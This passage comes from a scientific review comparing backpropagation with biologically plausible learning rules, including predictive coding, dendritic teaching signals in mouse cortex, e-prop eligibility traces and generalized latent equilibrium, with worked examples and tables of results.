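They then compared the two methods on tasks meant to resemble an animal's situation, with a separate search for the best learning rate for each:

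- When the weights changed after every single example, predictive coding learned faster and reached a lower final error. Backpropagation depended much more on averaging over batches.
- When a network alternated between two tasks, each with five of the ten classes in Fashion-MNIST, predictive coding forgot less of one while learning the other.
- When part of the assignment of labels to outputs was reshuffled at intervals, it adapted much better.
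- With fewer training examples, it made fewer errors.

It also did better on three classic reinforcement learning tasks and with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) explains the effect with the matrix S introduced above. In a linear network, backpropagation produces the needed change in the outputs, but distorted by the weights above each layer. S is built from the same weights, so dividing by it cancels much of the distortion. The benefit is largest in deep, narrow networks and in networks that have already been trained, where the weights distort most. For a single example, the cancellation is perfect if each layer has its own suitably chosen learning rate. In the bear's network, raising the rate for the output weights by 50% leaves the smell prediction unchanged. Oliviers and colleagues regard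 this adjustment as biologically implausible and use it as an upper bound. Their proofs cover linear networks, but they found similar benefits in small nonlinear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input.

The same matrix shows why this advantage is hard to combine with the results on scaling. Wherever S is close to the identity, predictive coding becomes backpropagation and loses the advantage. Kerjan and colleagues likewise used small nudges to reproduce backpropagation's gradient, so their ImageNet result is little evidence for or against prospective configuration. Goemaere and colleagues' method reaches the settled state quickly, so they could have found an advantage at larger scale, but the best settings in their search consistently approximated backpropagation.

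The 2024 benchmark also counts against a general advantage for predictive coding. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-5, fully clamped predictive coding scored 54.1% with the squared-error loss, compared with 66.3% for backpropagation. Predictive coding with centred nudging scored 67.2%, slightly above backpropagation. Those runs used batches of 128 and at most eight settling steps, so they did not test learning from single examples or a fully settled network. The advantage that Song and colleagues found is probably real for small networks learning online, but it has not carried over to ordinary batch training.

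The comparison also depends on how iterations are counted. Song and colleagues count each presentation of the data and the weight change that follows as one iteration, however many settling steps it contains. This is reasonable for an animal, which may have to learn from a single encounter with a predator and whose neurons settle by themselves. On a GPU, a method that needs half as many examples but ten times the computation for each takes five times as long. Song and colleagues acknowledge that settling takes a lot of computation, and suggest updating the weights at every settling step or using analogue hardware. The first is incremental predictive coding, which in the benchmark did best on the smallest networks and poorly on most of the larger ones.

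*Is Bio-Inspired Learning Better than Backprop?* (2022, last revised 2023) gives some independent support for the claim about small data. With only 20% of the training set, four of five biologically inspired algorithms beat backpropagation, by up to 5% in accuracy. They also reached a stable accuracy in fewer epochs, with Hebbian learning needing about 5 and backpropagation around 100. However, a stable accuracy can still be low, and the amount of computation per epoch can differ greatly between learning rules. The finding is about biologically inspired algorithms as a group, so it is weak evidence for predictive coding in particular.

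Song and colleagues' evidence about the brain does not depend on how much computation is needed. In one experiment they reanalysed, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course. The force pushed in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. After a period without any force, some participants had a single trial with the "blue" force on a red background. Their response to blue backgrounds changed afterwards, although they had not seen blue on that trial.

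Backpropagation cannot produce this in a network with one hidden unit for each context, because the blue unit is inactive when the background is red, so its output weights do not change. In a predictive coding network, the force partly activates the blue unit during settling, and the unit's output weights then change. Larger networks without this built-in structure behaved the same way. Researchers had already explained the data with an abstract model in which people infer the hidden context, so the experiment does not single out predictive coding. It still suggests that feedback can change what the brain represents before the synapses change. Any theory with a fixed forward pass would have to explain the result in some other way.

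## Teaching signals in cortical dendrites

Because behaviour alone cannot show what signal reaches an individual neuron during learning, experimenters have looked for that signal in the dendrites of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. A pyramidal cell's basal dendrites surround the cell body and receive mostly sensory input from earlier stages of processing. Its apical dendrite extends towards the surface of the cortex and branches into a tuft, which receives much of the feedback from other areas.

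Dendrites conduct current to the cell body, but according to *Local processors*, a 2026 review, they can also produce their own electrical spikes, depending on where and when their inputs arrive. A teaching signal in the tuft could therefore act on a neuron's synapses while the cell body continues to respond to sensory input. Because the teaching and sensory signals would be in different parts of the neuron, the brain would not need backpropagation's separate forward and backward phases.

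### Mice that controlled a few of their own neurons

To recognise a teaching signal, experimenters have to know how each neuron should change, which is unknown for most skills. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), from Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT, solved this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by choosing the neurons and deciding what each one would do. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the details and figures that follow are from the preprint.

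Each mouse faced a screen showing a striped pattern. The experimenters picked eight or ten neurons in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain, and randomly split them into two equal groups, P+ and P−. The pattern's angle depended on the average activity of P+ minus that of P−, so P+ activity turned it towards horizontal and P− activity turned it back towards vertical. A mouse that brought the pattern to horizontal within 28 seconds received a drop of sugar water. The experimenters set the target so that an untrained mouse would reach it in about half of the trials. The two groups were intermingled and started out equally active, so a mouse could not succeed just by raising activity in the whole area.

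Six mice trained for 14 days and earned more rewards over time. Activity in P+ stayed about the same, while activity in P− fell.

To find signals specific to the dendrites, Francioni and colleagues used a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. They recorded each neuron at two heights, near the cell body and just below the tuft. The two sites usually lit up together, and brighter events at one generally came with brighter events at the other. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicted dendritic brightness from cell-body brightness, then measured how far each event fell above or below it. If the line predicts a dendritic brightness of 2 and the dendrite reaches 2.5, this *residual* is +0.5, meaning the dendrite was more active than expected from the cell body. Two results suggest that the residuals capture signals specific to the dendrites. They fell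 under anaesthesia, which weakens feedback to the tuft, and also when the researchers switched on inhibitory cells that act on apical dendrites.

The residuals carried a small but real amount of information about the task. A simple classifier could use the residuals from the two seconds after a trial ended to separate rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. It could use those from the two seconds before the end to separate successes from failures with 57% accuracy, against the same chance level.

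The most important test compared the sign of the signal in the two groups. P+ dendrites were relatively more active when the error was falling, and P− dendrites when it was rising. The pattern appeared in all six mice and held among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both periods. If all neurons received the same scalar signal, the dendrites of both groups would respond in the same direction whenever the error fell.

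In a second set of mice, the researchers used light to switch on the inhibitory cells throughout training. This eliminated the opposing signals and disrupted learning. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' account of the *Nature* version also reports opposing signals in the two groups and a failure to learn without them. Harnett calls this "the first biological evidence" of learning from neuron-specific signals in the cortex.

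The experiment is good evidence that cortical neurons receive vector signals, and it counts against theories in which they learn only from a broadcast score. It is much weaker evidence for backpropagation. Every neuron in a group had the same effect on the pattern, so the experiment could test the sign of each neuron's signal but not whether the signal's size matched the neuron's contribution. In the small worked network, backpropagation had to give one hidden neuron twice the correction of the other, and the mouse data do not show that dendrites can do that.

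The signals also followed *changes* in the error, not the error itself. If the pattern stays constant but far from its target, backpropagation's error remains large, but a signal that follows the change in error is zero. Francioni and colleagues note that their results could also fit a form of target propagation.

The inhibition experiment is hard to interpret because silencing the tuft removes everything the tuft does. It also made the neurons less active overall. To allow for this, the researchers set the target from recordings made with the light on, so lower activity alone did not make the reward unattainable. But while the result shows that learning depends on activity in the apical dendrites, it does not show that learning depends on this particular signal.

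The source of the signals is unknown. They might come from higher cortical areas, from chemicals such as dopamine, or from the local circuit. Similar signals appeared in neurons that did not control the pattern but tended to fire with P+ or with P−. Those neurons may have been driving the P+ or P− neurons, in which case backpropagation would also give them a share of the error. Or the brain may assign credit by correlation, without identifying which neurons cause the result.

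The experiment also did not measure synapses, so the dendritic signals may only have adjusted activity from moment to moment. *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (Daie, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) measured connections in a related task. Mice moved a reward closer by activating a single chosen neuron in the motor cortex, and improved within about 40 trials. At the end of each day, the researchers stimulated small groups of neurons with light and recorded how their neighbours responded. When two sets of neurons became more correlated during the task, the connections between them tended to be stronger afterwards. In simulations, this happened when synapses within the motor cortex changed during learning, but not when only its inputs from elsewhere did. The measured relationship is weak, with a correlation of 0.06 over 82,000 pairs, though too consistent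 to be chance. It supports the idea that local synapses change during fast learning, but neither experiment traced a dendritic signal to a synapse that it changed.

### Gradients in the human brain

*Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) looked for backpropagation on a much larger scale. The team, mostly from Meta, used existing recordings of people looking at photographs. Eight people had each seen 10,000 scenes in a functional MRI scanner, which shows where brain activity occurs. Another four had seen 22,500 pictures during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which shows when it occurs.

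The researchers gave the same pictures to DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels. For each picture, they recorded every layer's activity and the gradient that backpropagation sent to that layer. They then fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to predict the brain's response, and tested it on pictures left out of the fitting.

If the brain runs something like backpropagation, activity resembling the gradients should appear after activity resembling the forward pass. The gradient-like activity should start in the highest visual areas and move down to the lower ones. Each layer's gradient should also match the same part of the brain as that layer's forward activity.

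The gradients predicted brain activity beyond what the forward activity could predict. This extra information was greatest in the later visual areas, between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after a picture appeared. But the gradients did not peak in the order that backpropagation computes them. In the forward pass, the match with brain activity peaked earlier for shallow layers than for deep ones, while the gradients of all layers peaked together, at the same time as the last forward layer.

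The gradients also matched the wrong locations in the brain. Areas farther from the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, tended to best match deeper layers in the forward pass, with a correlation of 0.35. For gradients the correlation was −0.27, so early visual areas tended to match the gradients of deep layers. Averaging over eight models of different kinds gave similar patterns.

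This is only weak evidence against backpropagated errors travelling down the visual system. The gradients came from particular models with their own weights and losses, and a brain that used backpropagation for another objective would have different gradients. The participants were looking at pictures, and nobody measured whether they learned anything. Scanners also average over very large numbers of neurons, which would largely cancel signals like those in the mice, where two intermingled groups of neurons received opposite signals.

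The positive result is no firmer, because a gradient depends on both the picture and how well the model handles it. Unusual pictures could produce large gradients in the model and strong responses in the brain even if the brain computes no gradient. Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks probably learn in different ways, and the alternatives they list include predictive coding and Hebbian rules.

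### Synapses that follow a change in activity

In O'Reilly's theory, the change from a predicted to an actual outcome serves as the error, so dendrites do not need to carry a separate error signal. O'Reilly proposes that both states originate in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, where many weak connections from higher cortical areas set up the prediction. A few very strong connections from lower areas fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and replace the prediction with the actual outcome. The pulvinar sends both states back to the cortex within 200 milliseconds, and the synapses there follow the contrastive Hebbian rule described in the previous section.

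The stimulation experiment described in the first section comes from Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, a paper that O'Reilly co-wrote. They worked on slices of hippocampus from young mice, stimulating the incoming fibres and injecting a matching low or high current into the receiving neuron. The table gives the stimulation rates in pulses a second and the strength of the synaptic response half an hour later, where 1 means no change, with its standard error:

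| First 100 ms | Second 100 ms | Rule predicts | Later response | Cells |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 25 | 50 | Strengthening | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 | 25 | Weakening | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| 25 | 25 | No change | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 | 50 | No change | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

The first two conditions contain the same total stimulation in a different order. The difference between their results is nearly four times its standard error, so a rule based only on total activity is very unlikely to be right. Jang and colleagues put the most stress on the contrast between rising and steadily high stimulation, but the evidence for it is weaker. That difference is 0.33, about twice its standard error.

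The experiment also changed the sending and receiving sides together every time, so it cannot distinguish the full rule from a simpler one that depends only on the change in the receiving neuron. The synapses were in the hippocampus, whereas O'Reilly's theory is mainly about the neocortex.

Jang and colleagues suggest how a synapse might calculate the difference between outcome and prediction. Calcium activates two enzymes: CaMKII, which strengthens synapses, and DAPK1, which weakens them. If CaMKII responds faster, its level reflects the recent outcome while DAPK1's still reflects the earlier prediction, and the balance between them determines how the synapse changes. They predict this difference in speed but have not yet tested it.

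O'Reilly argues against explicit error signals because they need separate populations of neurons and strictly separate pathways, for which there is little evidence in the cortex. The mouse experiment weakens this argument, since a single neuron can apparently keep a second signal in its dendrites. The two accounts could both be right. Jang and colleagues propose that neurons in layer 5 of the cortex, the type recorded in the mice, learn both slowly from changes in activity and quickly from strong events in the apical tuft. It is unclear whether their rule is related to the finding that the mouse signals followed changes in error, because Francioni and colleagues averaged over two-second windows, ten times as long as the period in Jang's experiment.

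### Networks that learn with bursts and dendrites

Several groups have built artificial networks around these features of real neurons. In *burst-dependent plasticity*, sensory input determines how often a neuron fires, and feedback to its tuft determines how many of those firings are bursts of several spikes in quick succession. In the version that Alexandre Payeur and colleagues published in 2021, a burst strengthens the neuron's active inputs and a single spike weakens them, in proportion to

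(1 − p) for a burst and −p for a single spike

where p is the neuron's recent average proportion of bursts. If p is 0.2, each burst counts +0.8 and each single spike −0.2, so nothing changes on average until feedback pushes the proportion up or down. REINFORCE has the same arithmetic, but there the fluctuations are random and a common reward gives them their meaning. Here, the feedback to each neuron supplies its own teaching signal.

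In *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*, Greedy, Zhu and colleagues extend the idea to feedback that reaches different cell types by different pathways and so controls the balance of excitation and inhibition in dendrites. Their simulated networks learned image recognition and reward-driven tasks. They predict that inhibitory neurons limit how many independent error signals the feedback can carry, which would give a reason for the density of these neurons to vary across the cortex.

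Burst models need synapses that pass on single spikes but filter out bursts, or the reverse. Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, point out that nobody has shown that the models still work with the more moderate and varied filtering of real synapses. Their method, *dendritic target propagation*, uses inhibition instead. Each excitatory neuron has a cell body and an apical dendrite, which receives excitation from the layer above and inhibition from local cells. The inhibition learns to cancel the excitation when the network responds to an image without a teaching input. A teaching input then pushes the output towards its target, which changes the excitation in a way the inhibition does not cancel, leaving an error signal in the dendrite.

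The worked network shows why this can match backpropagation, if we ignore that real firing rates cannot be negative. The output is −0.5, and the feedback weights are copies of the output weights, (1, 2). The dendrites of the two hidden neurons therefore receive (−0.5, −1), and the local cells learn to cancel this by supplying (0.5, 1). When the teaching input moves the output to its target of 1, the feedback becomes (1, 2). The local cells still supply (0.5, 1), so the total is (1.5, 3), the same corrections that backpropagation would send.

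Galloni and colleagues then changed one biological feature at a time in a network with two hidden layers, each with 500 excitatory neurons, and trained it on handwritten digits:

| Feature | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, trained by backpropagation | Little or none |
| No inhibitory cells at all | Large loss |
| Fixed random connections for inhibitory cells that act on cell bodies | Little or none |
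| Fixed random inputs to inhibitory cells that act on dendrites | Large loss |
| Hebbian learning at those inputs instead | Most of the loss recovered |
| Hebbian learning throughout, with no feedback between layers | Large loss |

Inhibition on the dendrite must be adjusted through learning, unlike inhibition on the cell body, which only has to be present. Without this learning, dendritic inhibition cannot cancel the feedback, and the error signal is wrong. Experimenters can test the resulting prediction that the inhibitory cells acting on dendrites change their responses as an animal learns.

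The exact rule for changing the excitatory synapses mattered less. Three rules reached comparable accuracy: one that used the dendritic signal directly, a contrastive Hebbian rule, and one modelled on strong dendritic events in the hippocampus. The third sometimes changed a weight in the opposite direction from backpropagation. A Hebbian rule that used only the cell body's activity did worse, and its updates were almost perpendicular to the gradient.

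These tests used feedback weights copied from the forward ones. When the researchers fixed the feedback weights at random values instead, the two sets became less similar during training, whereas they became more similar in Lillicrap and colleagues' original feedback alignment. Letting each feedback synapse learn from the change in its sending neuron's activity improved the match. The method therefore seems to work without weight transport, but the evidence comes from digits and a small artificial task with points arranged in spirals. The network also needs 15 time steps to settle before the teaching input arrives. Real neurons would need some way to distinguish the two periods, since different synapses learn in each.

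Lv, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dendritic Localized Learning*, tested a simpler dendritic model on harder tasks. Each neuron keeps its sensory input u in the basal dendrite and an expected activity x in the apical one, and the cell body computes the difference, x − u. The expected activities then adjust by the settling equation of predictive coding, but with separate, learned feedback weights in place of the copied forward weights. Learning adjusts these feedback weights to reduce each neuron's own error, so they do not need to follow the forward weights as they do in the Kolen-Pollack rule.

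The table gives the test accuracies in percent for convolutional networks with the same architecture:

| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Backpropagation | 99.56 | 92.68 | 95.35 | 75.10 |
| Predictive coding | 99.41 | 92.03 | 94.53 | 72.94 |
| Dendritic Localized Learning | 98.87 | 90.88 | 85.81 | 70.89 |
| Feedback alignment | 97.00 | 89.74 | 92.66 | 59.60 |

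The dendritic method's accuracy is about four points below backpropagation's on CIFAR-10 and almost ten points below it on photographs of house numbers, where even random feedback does better than the dendritic method. Lv and colleagues describe it as the best method that meets all three of their criteria for biological plausibility, which are separate feedback weights, local errors and no separate training phases. The other methods that meet these criteria may have been badly tuned. Equilibrium propagation scored 10.32% on CIFAR-10 in this comparison, no better than guessing, but Kerjan and colleagues have since used it to train a ten-layer network on ImageNet.

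The gap is much wider for language. A recurrent network predicting the next character in the Harry Potter books was right 33.7% of the time when trained with the dendritic method, 38.8% with predictive coding and 51.9% with backpropagation. On three time-series datasets, including electricity use and road traffic, the differences were small and backpropagation usually did best.

Lv and colleagues also measured how much learning the feedback weights helps. With fixed random feedback, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on MNIST and about one point on CIFAR-10, but it fell from 33.7% to 0.7% on the Harry Potter task. Image tests alone would have suggested that learning these weights hardly matters.

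### What Dale's law costs

Galloni and colleagues' first result in the table above suggests that separating excitation from inhibition does not hurt performance, at least on digits with backpropagation. *Diffusing Blame* tested a similar restriction on harder tasks using Error Diffusion, which has separate positive and negative streams. Weights cannot fall below zero, and connections always excite within a stream and inhibit between streams.

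This is not quite Dale's law, although the paper presents it that way. The same neuron in the positive stream excites the next layer's positive stream and inhibits its negative one. A real circuit would need an extra inhibitory cell to relay the inhibition. The experiments therefore measure how much fixing the sign of each connection hurts performance.

Error Diffusion sends the output errors straight to every layer, as direct feedback alignment does, but without random matrices. It assigns each hidden unit to one output. In a task with ten classes, for example, units 13 and 23 always receive the error for class 3. The signal is a coarse vector because a layer with hundreds of units receives only ten different errors.

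The sign-restricted network scored 96.7% on MNIST and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, while direct feedback alignment without the restriction scored 97.6% and 69.1%. The paper attributes the gap to Dale's law, but the two networks also used different learning rules. The restricted network had about 32 million weights and the other about 8 million, so a shortage of weights is unlikely to explain the result. By the end of training, though, 37% of the restricted network's weights had fallen to their minimum value and contributed almost nothing.

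The control tasks allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers ran Error Diffusion both with and without the restriction. Three of the tasks involve moving a simulated body, and Craftax is an exploration game. The numbers are average rewards over five runs, so higher is better:

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Craftax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Backpropagation | 3,520 | 6,740 | 8,478 | 27.0 |
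| Error Diffusion, signs free | 3,498 | 7,616 | 9,804 | 23.0 |
| Error Diffusion, signs fixed | 5,494 | 6,891 | 6,670 | 20.9 |

Fixing the signs helped on HalfCheetah, made no clear difference on Ant, and appears to have hurt on Humanoid, where results varied widely between runs. On Craftax, most of the drop in performance came from replacing backpropagation with Error Diffusion, and the further drop from fixing the signs was too small to distinguish from chance.

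Results from one simulated animal give engineers using ordinary computers little reason to adopt fixed-sign pathways. The restriction makes more sense for analogue and optical devices, where a weight is often a physical quantity that cannot be negative. *Diffusing Blame* suggests that fixed-sign pathways would suit such hardware, but all its experiments ran in software.

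## Learning across time with eligibility traces

A teaching signal often arrives long after the activity that led to it. A rat that takes the wrong turn in a maze may have made its mistake seconds earlier, when it misjudged a landmark, and the activity of the neurons that responded to the landmark has since changed. A brain has no known way of replaying its past the way backpropagation through time does, but each synapse could keep a fading record of its recent activity, called an *eligibility trace*. When the teaching signal arrives, it acts on what remains of the trace.

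### Replaying the past or carrying it forward

Backpropagation through time stores about N × T numbers for a network of N neurons running for T steps, so memory use grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. A thousand neurons running for a thousand steps need about a million numbers. Engineers often save memory by cutting the sequence into shorter windows, but the network then cannot learn from anything that happened before the current window.

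*Real-time recurrent learning*, which Ronald Williams and David Zipser introduced in 1989, computes the same gradient without looking back. Suppose each neuron's state hⱼ fades by a factor α at every step and gathers input from the other neurons' outputs zᵢ:

hⱼ(t) = α hⱼ(t−1) + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ zᵢ(t−1),  zⱼ(t) = f(hⱼ(t))

For one weight wⱼᵢ, let Pₖ(t) be how much neuron k's state would now differ if that weight had been slightly larger all along. The algorithm updates this number as the network runs:

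Pₖ(t) = α Pₖ(t−1) + Σₗ wₖₗ f′(hₗ(t−1)) Pₗ(t−1) + (zᵢ(t−1) if k = j)

The first term is the influence that neuron k retains from its own past state, the second is the influence that reaches it through other neurons, and the third is the weight's direct effect on the neuron it feeds into. When an error appears, the algorithm can compute the gradient from information it already has.

The drawback is that the algorithm needs a lot of memory and computation. Each of the N² weights can influence all N neurons, so the algorithm stores N³ numbers, and updating each one requires a sum over N neurons. A network of a thousand neurons would need a billion stored numbers and around a trillion multiplications per step. The method also isn't local, because the record for one synapse has to include its effects on neurons all over the network.

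### How e-prop splits the gradient

Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, found a way to separate the part of the gradient that a synapse can compute for itself. Suppose wⱼᵢ is slightly larger at step s. This raises the state of neuron j in proportion to zᵢ(s−1), and by a later step t a fraction αᵗ⁻ˢ of the rise remains. What remains changes the neuron's output by the slope f′(hⱼ(t)). If Gⱼ(t) is how much the loss changes with that output, the contribution to the gradient is

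Gⱼ(t) f′(hⱼ(t)) αᵗ⁻ˢ zᵢ(s−1)

The full gradient is the sum of these contributions over every pair of steps with s no later than t. Backpropagation through time in effect groups them by s, when the weight acted, and so has to wait for all the consequences. Bellec and colleagues group them by t instead, which gives

∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = Σₜ Gⱼ(t) f′(hⱼ(t)) mⱼᵢ(t),  mⱼᵢ(t) = α mⱼᵢ(t−1) + zᵢ(t−1)

The eligibility trace is f′(hⱼ(t)) mⱼᵢ(t) and depends only on the past activity of the two neurons the synapse joins. Gⱼ(t) is the *learning signal* for neuron j. Nothing so far is approximate, but the exact learning signal depends on the future, because a neuron's current output can affect other neurons later and, through them, the loss.

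The method, called *e-prop*, ignores those later effects and uses only the errors at the output at that moment:

Gⱼ(t) ≈ Σₖ Bⱼₖ (yₖ(t) − yₖ*(t))

where yₖ is output k, yₖ* its target and Bⱼₖ a feedback weight. This is direct feedback again, with the same choice of feedback weights. *Symmetric* e-prop copies the output weights, *random* e-prop uses fixed random ones, and *adaptive* e-prop lets the feedback weights learn by a rule that mirrors the one for the output weights.

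For example, take one neuron with α = 0.5, a linear activation function and an input weight w = 0.8. It receives an input of 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards. The network multiplies the neuron's state at step 3 by an output weight of 2 to predict a reward of 0.4. The actual reward, which arrives at that step, is 1, so the error is −0.6. Multiplying this error by the output weight gives a learning signal of −1.2.

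| Step | Input | State | Trace | Learning signal | Product |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −1.2 | −0.3 |

The gradient is −0.3, so gradient descent raises the weight, even though its input ended two steps before the reward. Backpropagation through time computes the same gradient by sending −1.2 back through the two steps and halving it at each one.

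Adding a second neuron shows what the approximation leaves out. It has the same α, receives half of the first neuron's output one step later, and adds its own state to the prediction. The prediction is now 0.8 and the error is −0.2. A small increase in w raises the prediction by half that increase through the first neuron's memory, and by the same amount through the second neuron. The true gradient is −0.2, but e-prop includes only the first route and computes −0.1. If the first neuron's direct link to the output is removed, the true gradient is −0.3 and symmetric e-prop computes zero.

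E-prop amounts to real-time recurrent learning without the sum over other neurons. This leaves one trace per synapse, or N² traces for N neurons, and each step takes about as much computation as running the network. A thousand neurons need a million traces, as many numbers as backpropagation through time stores for a thousand steps. E-prop therefore saves memory only when the sequence has more steps than the network has neurons, but it can update the weights at any moment. In 2019, James Murray independently derived a similar rule for non-spiking networks, called random feedback local online learning (RFLO).

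Neuroscientists call a rule of this form a *three-factor rule* because it combines the activity of the sending neuron, the state of the receiving neuron and a third signal from elsewhere. Bellec and colleagues suggest that calcium and the enzyme CaMKII could serve as traces, and dopamine as the third signal. Older three-factor rules for learning from reward sent the same scalar signal to every neuron, whereas e-prop requires a different signal at each neuron. Bellec and colleagues cite evidence that dopamine signals differ between target populations.

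### Speech, delayed decisions and Atari games

Bellec and colleagues tested e-prop mainly on networks of spiking neurons, using a surrogate gradient, a smooth substitute for the undefined slope of a spike. Their first task was TIMIT, a set of recorded sentences from 630 speakers. In one version, the network had to identify which of 61 speech sounds occurred in each 10-millisecond slice. In a harder version, it had to transcribe the sequence of sounds in the whole sentence. E-prop came close to backpropagation through time on both, using 800 neurons for the first and 2,400 for the second.

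The second task, taken from experiments on rodents, tests memory more directly. A simulated animal runs along a track, sees several cues on its left and right, and later has to turn towards the side that had more of them. A trial lasts 2,250 milliseconds. The cues appear during the first 1,050 milliseconds, and the learning signal is zero until the last 150.

An ordinary spiking neuron's trace fades far too quickly for this. With a typical time constant of 20 milliseconds, it shrinks by a factor of more than 10²² in 1,050 milliseconds. But many neurons in the cortex also adapt, so each spike makes the next one harder to trigger for a while. In the model, each spike raises the neuron's firing threshold, which then drifts back over hundreds of milliseconds or several seconds. The synapse has a second trace that fades at about the same rate as the threshold. With a time constant of two seconds,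 nearly 60% of this trace is left after 1,050 milliseconds.

With adapting neurons, all three versions of e-prop learned the task, though somewhat more slowly than backpropagation through time. Without adapting neurons, even backpropagation through time failed, so the slow variable is also needed to remember the cues. Experimenters could check Bellec and colleagues' prediction that eligibility traces last longer at synapses onto neurons in which the effects of past activity last longer.

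They also built a case where the dropped term matters. When they put extra layers of neurons between the recurrent network and the output, backpropagation through time still learned the task, but symmetric e-prop did not. As in the example above, the neurons that remembered the cues no longer had a direct link to the output. Random e-prop sends such neurons a signal, but Bellec and colleagues expect it to share the weakness of random feedback on hard image tasks. *Astrocyte-gated multi-timescale plasticity for online continual learning in deep spiking neural networks* similarly combines e-prop's traces with errors broadcast directly to the hidden layers.

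For Atari games, the network had to learn from rewards alone. Each synapse multiplies its trace by the neuron's own learning signal, keeps a fading record of the product, and changes when the reward is better or worse than expected. The network reached a competitive score on Pong. On Fishing Derby, which requires more memory, it matched reference methods that trained conventional recurrent networks offline. Earlier systems had needed either several players or replay of old games to keep learning stable. Bellec and colleagues used a single player without replay, and instead started with short episodes and gradually lengthened them. Two games are a small sample, and their suggestion that the method would handle most such tasks is a conjecture.

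### Do e-prop networks resemble brain recordings?

A learning rule can satisfy the constraints on synapses and still produce activity unlike a brain's. In *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?*, Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025) trained non-spiking recurrent networks on tasks that monkeys had performed during neural recordings. They rotated each network's activity patterns to fit the recordings as well as possible and measured the remaining distance, where zero is a perfect match.

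Because networks usually become more brain-like as they get better at a task, Liu and colleagues compared the rules at equal accuracy. They also varied the size of the starting weights, as a multiple of the default. These are the distances for a reaching task, at about 80% of full accuracy on a normalised scale:

| Starting weights | Before training | Backpropagation through time | E-prop |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
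| 0 | 0.565 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| 0.5 | 0.529 | 0.423 | 0.437 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.398 | 0.407 |
| 1.5 | 0.508 | 0.428 | 0.432 |

The results of the two rules differ by at most 0.014, whereas changing the starting weights moves the result by up to 0.063. An untrained network with the default starting weights is almost as close to the recordings as a trained one whose weights started at zero. The network's architecture could also matter more than the learning rule.

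The measure can distinguish learning rules, since node perturbation and evolution strategies produced networks further from the recordings at the same accuracy. But e-prop did not fully match backpropagation through time. Near full accuracy on the reaching task, e-prop's networks were slightly further from the recordings, and on a third dataset their average distance was 0.442, compared with 0.395 for backpropagation through time. With few training runs per condition, the comparison could easily miss small real differences.

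Different learning rules can lead to similar activity by the end of training, so Liu and colleagues do not claim to have identified the brain's rule. Their result removes one possible objection to e-prop. It also weakens a common argument for backpropagation through time, because a trained network's resemblance to the cortex is little evidence that the cortex learned in the same way.

### Neurons that anticipate their errors

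An eligibility trace keeps a record of past activity until the error arrives. A network can also estimate the error before it arrives. Ellenberger, Haider and colleagues do this with *generalized latent equilibrium* (GLE) in *Backpropagation through space, time and the brain* (2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026).

A neuron's membrane smooths its input, so its voltage u lags behind. But neurons can also respond to how fast their voltage is changing, for example because a slower current opposes it. Their output then depends on

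u + τ du/dt

where τ is a time constant. If the voltage is 1 and rising by 2 per second, and τ is 0.1 seconds, this gives 1.2, which is where the voltage will be 0.1 seconds later if it keeps rising at the same rate. Each neuron in GLE has one time constant for the smoothing and another for the anticipation, so it can respond to the past, the present or an estimate of the near future.

As in predictive coding, learning lowers an energy made up of squared local errors. A second set of neurons, with the two time constants swapped, carries errors back towards the input. If a forward neuron delays the signal, its partner advances the error by the same amount, so the error lines up with the input that caused it. Each weight then changes in proportion to its neuron's current error times its current input. This requires storing one extra error per neuron, compared with one trace per synapse in e-prop.

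The exact calculation requires an average over the future error. GLE replaces this average with the straight-line extrapolation above. For a regular oscillation, the extrapolation gets the timing exactly right but overestimates the size. If the oscillation's angular frequency times τ is 0.1, the extrapolated error is 1% too large. If the product is 1, it is twice the correct size, and if 10, about a hundred times. The smoothing in the error neurons limits this exaggeration. Ellenberger and colleagues found that the fast fluctuations tended to average out when learning was slow enough, but the method is not guaranteed to find a good solution when the fluctuations are strong.

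GLE trained a chain of two neurons to match both the weights and the time constants of a target chain. Ordinary backpropagation of the current error failed because it did not account for the delays, and backpropagation through time succeeded only when its window was long enough. One of the larger tests was MNIST-1D, in which a short meaningful pattern appears at a random place in a noisy signal. A standard network without memory scored about 60% even though it received the whole signal at once, while two conventional sequence models averaged over 90%. Ellenberger and colleagues report that GLE took longer to learn but reached a competitive score. On one-second recordings of spoken commands, it scored higher than the network without memory and close to the conventional sequence models.

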